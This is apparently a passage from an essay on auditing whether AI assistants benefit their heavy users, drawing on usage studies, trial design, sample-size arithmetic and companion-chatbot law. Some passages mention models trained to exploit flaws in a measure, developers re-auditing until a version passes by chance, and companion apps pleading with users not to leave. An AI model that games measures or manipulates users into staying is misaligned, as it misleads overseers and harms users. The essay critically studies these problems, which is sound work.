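Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common scale. Suppose the man can't say whether comfort tonight matters more to him than his friendship with his brother. If he were indifferent, a small bonus on one side, such as a free dinner, would settle the matter. If the bonus makes no difference, there may be no exchange rate between the two for an assistant to discover. Standard expected utility theory assumes that people can rank any two options, but they deny that a rational person must satisfy the theory.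 They add that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes instead that AI systems be aligned with standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. Doctors already follow standards of this kind. A good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, however much the patient wants them, and doesn't need a theory of the patient's whole welfare to refuse. Similarly, a tutor should make a student try first, while a coding assistant should deliver the code. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec that fits this view, a developer has set up the assistant as a maths tutor that gives hints, and it keeps giving hints when a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem.

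This answers the worry about a company's power better than a welfare score does, because the man can read the standard for a companion and check whether the product meets it. It also explains why the same student might reasonably get an essay from one product and questions from another.

People who negotiate a standard will ask for what they want, so a defender of preferences could object that the standard still depends on preferences. It does, but preferences about how all companion apps should behave, which people form in advance and have to defend to others, are different from a wish to keep talking at one in the morning. A more serious difficulty is that medicine took centuries to develop its standards, and nobody has agreed on the role of an assistant that can be a tutor, a colleague and a confidant on the same day.

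The companies are filling that gap themselves. OpenAI uses public feedback to revise the Model Spec, and any employee can propose a change, but people inside the company approve the final text. The lonely man can send OpenAI his objections to the rule about companionship, but he has no vote on it.

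## Which standard an audit should apply

A developer has to score a huge number of replies during training, so it needs quick, cheap measures. An auditor may need only one careful answer every few months, which leaves time to wait for exam results or to ask people in the spring what they think of how they spent the winter. A few thousand volunteers are enough, and the auditor can compare people who use the assistant with similar people who have stopped.

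An audit's measure is also harder to game if the developer never trains on it, because training then doesn't reward the model for exploiting the measure's flaws. This protection weakens if the developer keeps auditing new versions until one passes. Suppose it audits ten versions that do users no good, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. An auditor can reduce this risk by testing only the version the developer plans to release, and by repeating any surprising result with new people.

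### Whether the amount of use is worth auditing

Recent studies suggest that counting the assistant's heaviest users as harmed would be a poor test, although it would be the easiest audit to run.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports a survey of 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, 624 of whom answered again in September. Participants rated their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves and how their relationships were going, and Anthropic matched their answers to its usage records. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that minutes, active days and numbers of conversations on the Claude website and app had almost no relationship with any of the four ratings, even among the heaviest users. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, heavier use was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction and a slightly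 stronger sense of being capable.

People who said they used AI deliberately gave higher ratings on all four measures. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that deliberate use statistically accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and 3% in life satisfaction.

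The contrast between deliberate use and amount of use may also be partly due to how Anthropic measured them. People rated their deliberateness and their well-being in the same survey, so a good mood or a tendency to give high ratings could have raised both scores. The minutes of use came from Anthropic's records, which mood doesn't affect in the same way. Those records also cover only Claude, so someone who appears to be a light user may use ChatGPT heavily.

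Even so, the questions about deliberate use are more relevant to the revealed-preference objection than minutes of use are. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, explains that the score covers whether people can control their use and whether they use AI on purpose. In the March survey, 69% said they could easily go a day without AI if they wanted to. On the rest of the scale, Faisal reports that 76% felt in control of how much they used AI, but 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit. The programmer and the woman who can't cut back would have similar usage records but answer these questions very differently.

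Over the six months, people's rating of their sense of being capable fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. In that youngest group, 25% reported that a skill had declined because of AI, compared with 7% of participants aged 45 or older. Faisal reports Anthropic's view that rising use of Claude did not explain the fall, and that many young people start a course or a new job in September. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what caused it. But life satisfaction hardly moved, so an audit that measured only life satisfaction would have missed the change that matters most for the student.

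Anthropic was studying its own customers and had a financial interest in finding that heavy use is harmless. It also wrote its own questions, although Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said validated questionnaires would have been fairly easy to use. Only 28% of the original group answered in September, and people whose lives had got worse may have been less inclined to reply. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but said the results matched what he had observed.

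#### A trial that assigned voices but not hours

In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the heaviest users fared worst, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this link held after allowing for how lonely, sociable and dependent on the chatbot people had been at the start. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company helped to publish a result unfavourable to its own product.

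The researchers randomly assigned each person a text chatbot, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, along with a type of topic, but they did not randomise the amount of use. They asked everyone to talk for at least five minutes a day and let them decide how much longer to continue, so some people might have talked for longer because they were having a bad month. The range of use was also narrow. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks for three hours a night.

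The trial is better evidence about design. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. Among people who used it for equally long, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. But the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot, so people who typed for six minutes may differ from people who talked for six because the voice was lively. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial, but everybody used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain the fall.

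#### Companion users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. The paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, is the final version of the survey mentioned earlier, in which people who used the service intensely reported higher well-being but those who used it for companionship reported lower. The researchers came from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had public and charitable funding, and had no access to the company's internal information.

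Among people who mainly used chatbots for something other than companionship, the coefficient linking intensity of use to well-being was 0.30. For companionship users it was 0.31 lower, or −0.01, so intense companionship users were not noticeably worse off than casual ones. The well-being gap between companionship users and everyone else was wider at high intensity because the others reported higher well-being the more intensely they used chatbots.

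The "intensity" score also partly measures enthusiasm. Only two of its seven questions are about behaviour (daily time spent using chatbots and the number of chatbots used), while the other five are about how attached people feel and how far chatbots are part of their routine. Among the 237 people who shared their chat histories, intensity had no clear link with well-being.

Even identifying companionship users is hard. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Under this broader definition, companionship users still reported lower well-being, but the gap no longer varied with intensity. An auditor who recruited only people who gave companionship as their main reason would miss most of those who describe their chatbot as a companion.

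A press summary can also reverse a result of this kind, as Stanford's (2026) did. The paper's model implies that intense use was associated with higher well-being among people with small social networks, and more strongly than among people with many close contacts (0.36 against 0.14, for networks one standard deviation below and above average). Stanford announced that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks, who did report lower well-being in general.

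None of this shows what caused what. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and that their survey cannot distinguish this from harm done by the chatbot.

Following people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the start tended to stay that way, and continued engagement went with lower well-being, mainly because those users spent less time with other people in person. The estimated path from early engagement through later engagement to well-being was only −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured later chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so they can't rule out that some participants lost touch with friends first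 and then turned to the chatbot. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, whose results suggest that loneliness leads people to chatbots, which then add to it.

How much people use an assistant is worth recording because it can help an auditor decide whom to ask, but it is a poor measure of whether the assistant does them any good. To judge that, the auditor needs to know what their lives would be like without the assistant.

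### Choosing the comparison

Tappin's point about flattering chatbots applies to all of an assistant's effects, because they depend on what the assistant replaces. In one experiment that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after either kind of conversation, and did not fall after YouTube or quiet thought. A researcher who compared GPT-3 only with YouTube would have concluded that chatbots relieve loneliness, but would have found no difference if the only comparison had been with a stranger.

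Being in the comparison group can also harm people. A trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot found that it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks, compared with being on a waiting list. Critics replied that waiting for treatment may make people feel worse, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. But a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise be on one.

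A two-week trial with students gave a less favourable result than the 15-minute experiment. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues divided 296 first-year students into three groups. Some texted another first-year chosen at random, some talked every day to a chatbot the researchers had designed to be warm and supportive, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot. The chatbot lifted students' mood at the time, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Students were much more likely to offer support in return when their partner was human, and the researchers think this explains the difference.

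This is good evidence that relief over an evening differs from benefit over two weeks, and that ratings of single conversations can't replace an audit. It is weaker evidence that a lonely student should stop using the app, because the researchers found each student a partner, another new student who had agreed to take part. Nobody does this for the divorced man. If his real alternative is a notebook, the trial suggests that the chatbot neither helps nor harms him. The result is more useful to the university, which could introduce its students to one another.

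The man's alternative probably varies from night to night. Suppose that an evening with the assistant is 1 point better for him than television and 4 points worse than seeing his brother. If it replaces television on three nights out of four and a visit with his brother on the other, the average effect is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points a night. He would be right to think that the assistant improves most of his evenings, but it would still make his life slightly worse. He could keep most of the benefit by ringing his brother once or twice a week. Neither he nor the developer can see the loss from the evenings he spends with the assistant, because it comes from visits that didn't happen.

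An auditor should therefore choose the comparison to fit the question. To learn whether users are better off with the assistant, the auditor should compare them with people who have stopped using it and are free to do whatever they like instead. To learn whether the developer could have served them better, the auditor should compare them with people given a different version, perhaps one that doesn't ask follow-up questions. An assistant could pass the first test and fail the second if it leaves people slightly better off but an equally affordable version would have helped them much more.

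Researchers who can't assign people to stop using an AI sometimes compare users with similar people who don't use one. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this with the Reddit posts of people who took up AI companions and people who did not, and reports mixed effects. This matching can account only for differences that show up in what people post, so a divorce that someone never mentioned online would still distort the result.

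### A worked audit

Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether a general-purpose assistant is good for its heavy users. The company draws a random list of adults from the top tenth of users by time over the past three months, and the auditor invites them to take part, because advertising for volunteers would attract people who already had strong feelings about AI. The auditor also contacts some people who were in the top tenth a year ago but have since left. If many of them say they stopped easily because they were getting nothing from the assistant, that supports the objection's premises about leaving and learning.

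The auditor begins with the logs, with each person's consent. The logs record when people use the assistant, roughly what they use it for, whether they set limits and remove them, and how often they stay after saying goodbye. The auditor can use these records to check what people remember about their own use, but not to show that they benefited from it.

The next standard is later approval. Two weeks after a set of conversations, the auditor shows each person a few of them, chosen at random, along with the total time they took, and asks whether each was worth it. The choice is random because people relying on memory would tend to recall the most intense conversation or the last one. The auditor also asks how much they would like to use the assistant over the next month, and later compares the answer with how much they use it.

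The auditor then asks whether people have tried to cut back, how many times, and how long each attempt lasted. The auditor also asks how people are functioning in sleep, work or study, and time with other people, and these questions can follow the clinical criteria for impairment. Where an outside measure exists, the auditor should use it, which for the student means an exam taken without the assistant.

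Finally, the auditor randomly assigns half the participants to go four weeks without the assistant. The others take a single day off, as in the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The auditor also randomizes how much each person is offered, so that the trial includes some who would refuse a small sum. The programmer can't be expected to risk her job, so people who rely on the assistant at work could take the break only on evenings and weekends. The trial would then not cover her working hours, and the auditor would have to judge those by her later approval and the quality of her code.

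Participants know which group they are in, so those who expect a break to help may report that it did. Sleep tracker data or call records, from participants willing to share them, are less prone to this bias than questionnaires.

#### How many people it takes

The earlier rule of 15.7/*d*² people per group comes from the formula

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain. For *d* = 0.1, about the size of the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, this gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group.

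That assumes the auditor measures the outcome once. Also measuring it before the break lets the auditor adjust for some of the differences between people that have nothing to do with the assistant. If the two scores correlate at *r*, the auditor needs 1 − *r*² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 51%, or about 800 per group.

Other problems increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of participants drop out, the auditor must recruit about 1,960 per group to end up with 1,570. If a fifth of the people on a break secretly carry on as before, the average difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08, raising the number needed to about 2,450. Studying companionship and practical use separately would double the total. Rare outcomes can require similarly large samples. Detecting one extra case of apparent dependency for every 23 users, the effect Kirk and colleagues estimated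 for warmer models, would take roughly 1,500 people per group.

A trial of this size is also informative if it finds no effect. With 1,570 people per group and an estimate of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07. The auditor could then conclude that heavy use makes little difference on average. A trial with a hundred people could not show this.

#### Which results would vindicate heavy use

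The auditor should write down in advance what would count as a good or bad result, since almost any mix of findings will fit some interpretation afterwards.

| Evidence | Counts in favour of heavy use | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Later approval | People think most of their conversations were worth the time | People regret many of them, though they liked them at the time |
| Cutting back | Few have wanted to, or those who tried succeeded | Many have tried repeatedly and failed |
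| Functioning | Work, sleep and friendships are as good as those of similar people | They have got worse as use has grown |
| During the break | People are worse off, and not just for the first few days | People are better off by the end |
| After the break | People go back to the amount of use they said they wanted | People go back to more than they wanted |

The programmer would probably fall in the middle column throughout, and her five hours a day would need no further justification. The woman who can't cut back would probably fall in the right-hand column. If most heavy users resembled her, a defender of revealed preference could no longer cite their return visits as evidence that the assistant was good for them.

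The lonely man may well give mixed results. Suppose he approves of his evenings, has never tried to stop, becomes less lonely during the break and then goes back to three hours a night. The auditor should show him both his own scores and the average effect on people like him, since a change in one person's scores may be chance. If he says he sees the difference and still prefers his evenings as they were, his choice is much better informed than it was before the trial. The auditor could reasonably count that as approval and still report the loneliness separately, for readers who think company is part of a good life whatever he prefers. If he is surprised and decides to see his brother on Sundays, his earlier approval rested on a mistake.

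An average can hide people like him or the woman. If nine in ten heavy users gain 0.05 standard deviations from the assistant and the rest lose 0.45, the average effect is zero. The auditor should therefore choose a few groups to analyze separately before the trial starts, such as people who have tried to cut back and people who mostly talk about their personal lives. Searching for groups afterwards would turn up some that did badly by chance.

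#### Who can carry it out

An outsider can run surveys and pay people to take a break from an assistant, but can't draw a random sample of heavy users or see the logs without the company's help. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often address the companies' own questions. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude usage data, using a tool that protects users' privacy.

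That is better than a company studying itself, but it falls short of an independent audit. Anthropic paid for the runs and reviewed every output for quality, privacy and safety problems before passing it on. There are good reasons to check for privacy, but a company that can also withhold a result because of its quality has some control over the findings. An audit would be more convincing if the auditor publicly registered the questions and analysis beforehand and a third party did the privacy check.

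### What the law asks for

The law on companion chatbots and addictive design mostly sets a lower bar than this audit. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the concerns about manipulation. As Tappin explains, it prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending to, and the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

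This standard requires both manipulation and harm. It also depends on a comparison, and Tappin found no explanation in the Act or its guidelines of which comparison to use. If a companion app answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay, the plea clearly changes what some users do compared with a version that says goodnight back. It might not change what a user does compared with having no app, since he could have been up watching television anyway. Even on the first comparison, a regulator would have to show that the extra minutes did him significant harm, which might be possible if he lost sleep over months because of them.

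American states have tended to require particular safeguards. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to maintain a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York requires a similar crisis procedure and regular reminders to users of any age that the companion is not human. These rules address deception and suicide, so they do little for a user who knows he is talking to a machine and is not in crisis.

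Laws on addictive design have mainly protected children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 restricts "addictive feeds" for users under 18. It defines these feeds by how a service uses personal data to select posts, so a regulator doesn't need to show that anyone is addicted. That makes the law easier to enforce, but the law doesn't cover adults' conversations with an assistant. The eight states suing OpenAI rely mainly on a claim of deception.

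None of these laws requires a company to show that adults are better off for using its product. A defender of revealed preference will approve, and there is a good case for reserving fines for deception and serious harm, because courts would struggle to decide whether a contented man ought to see more of his brother. But a university or health service that is about to give an assistant to thousands of people could go further than the law and make a trial like this one a condition of the contract.
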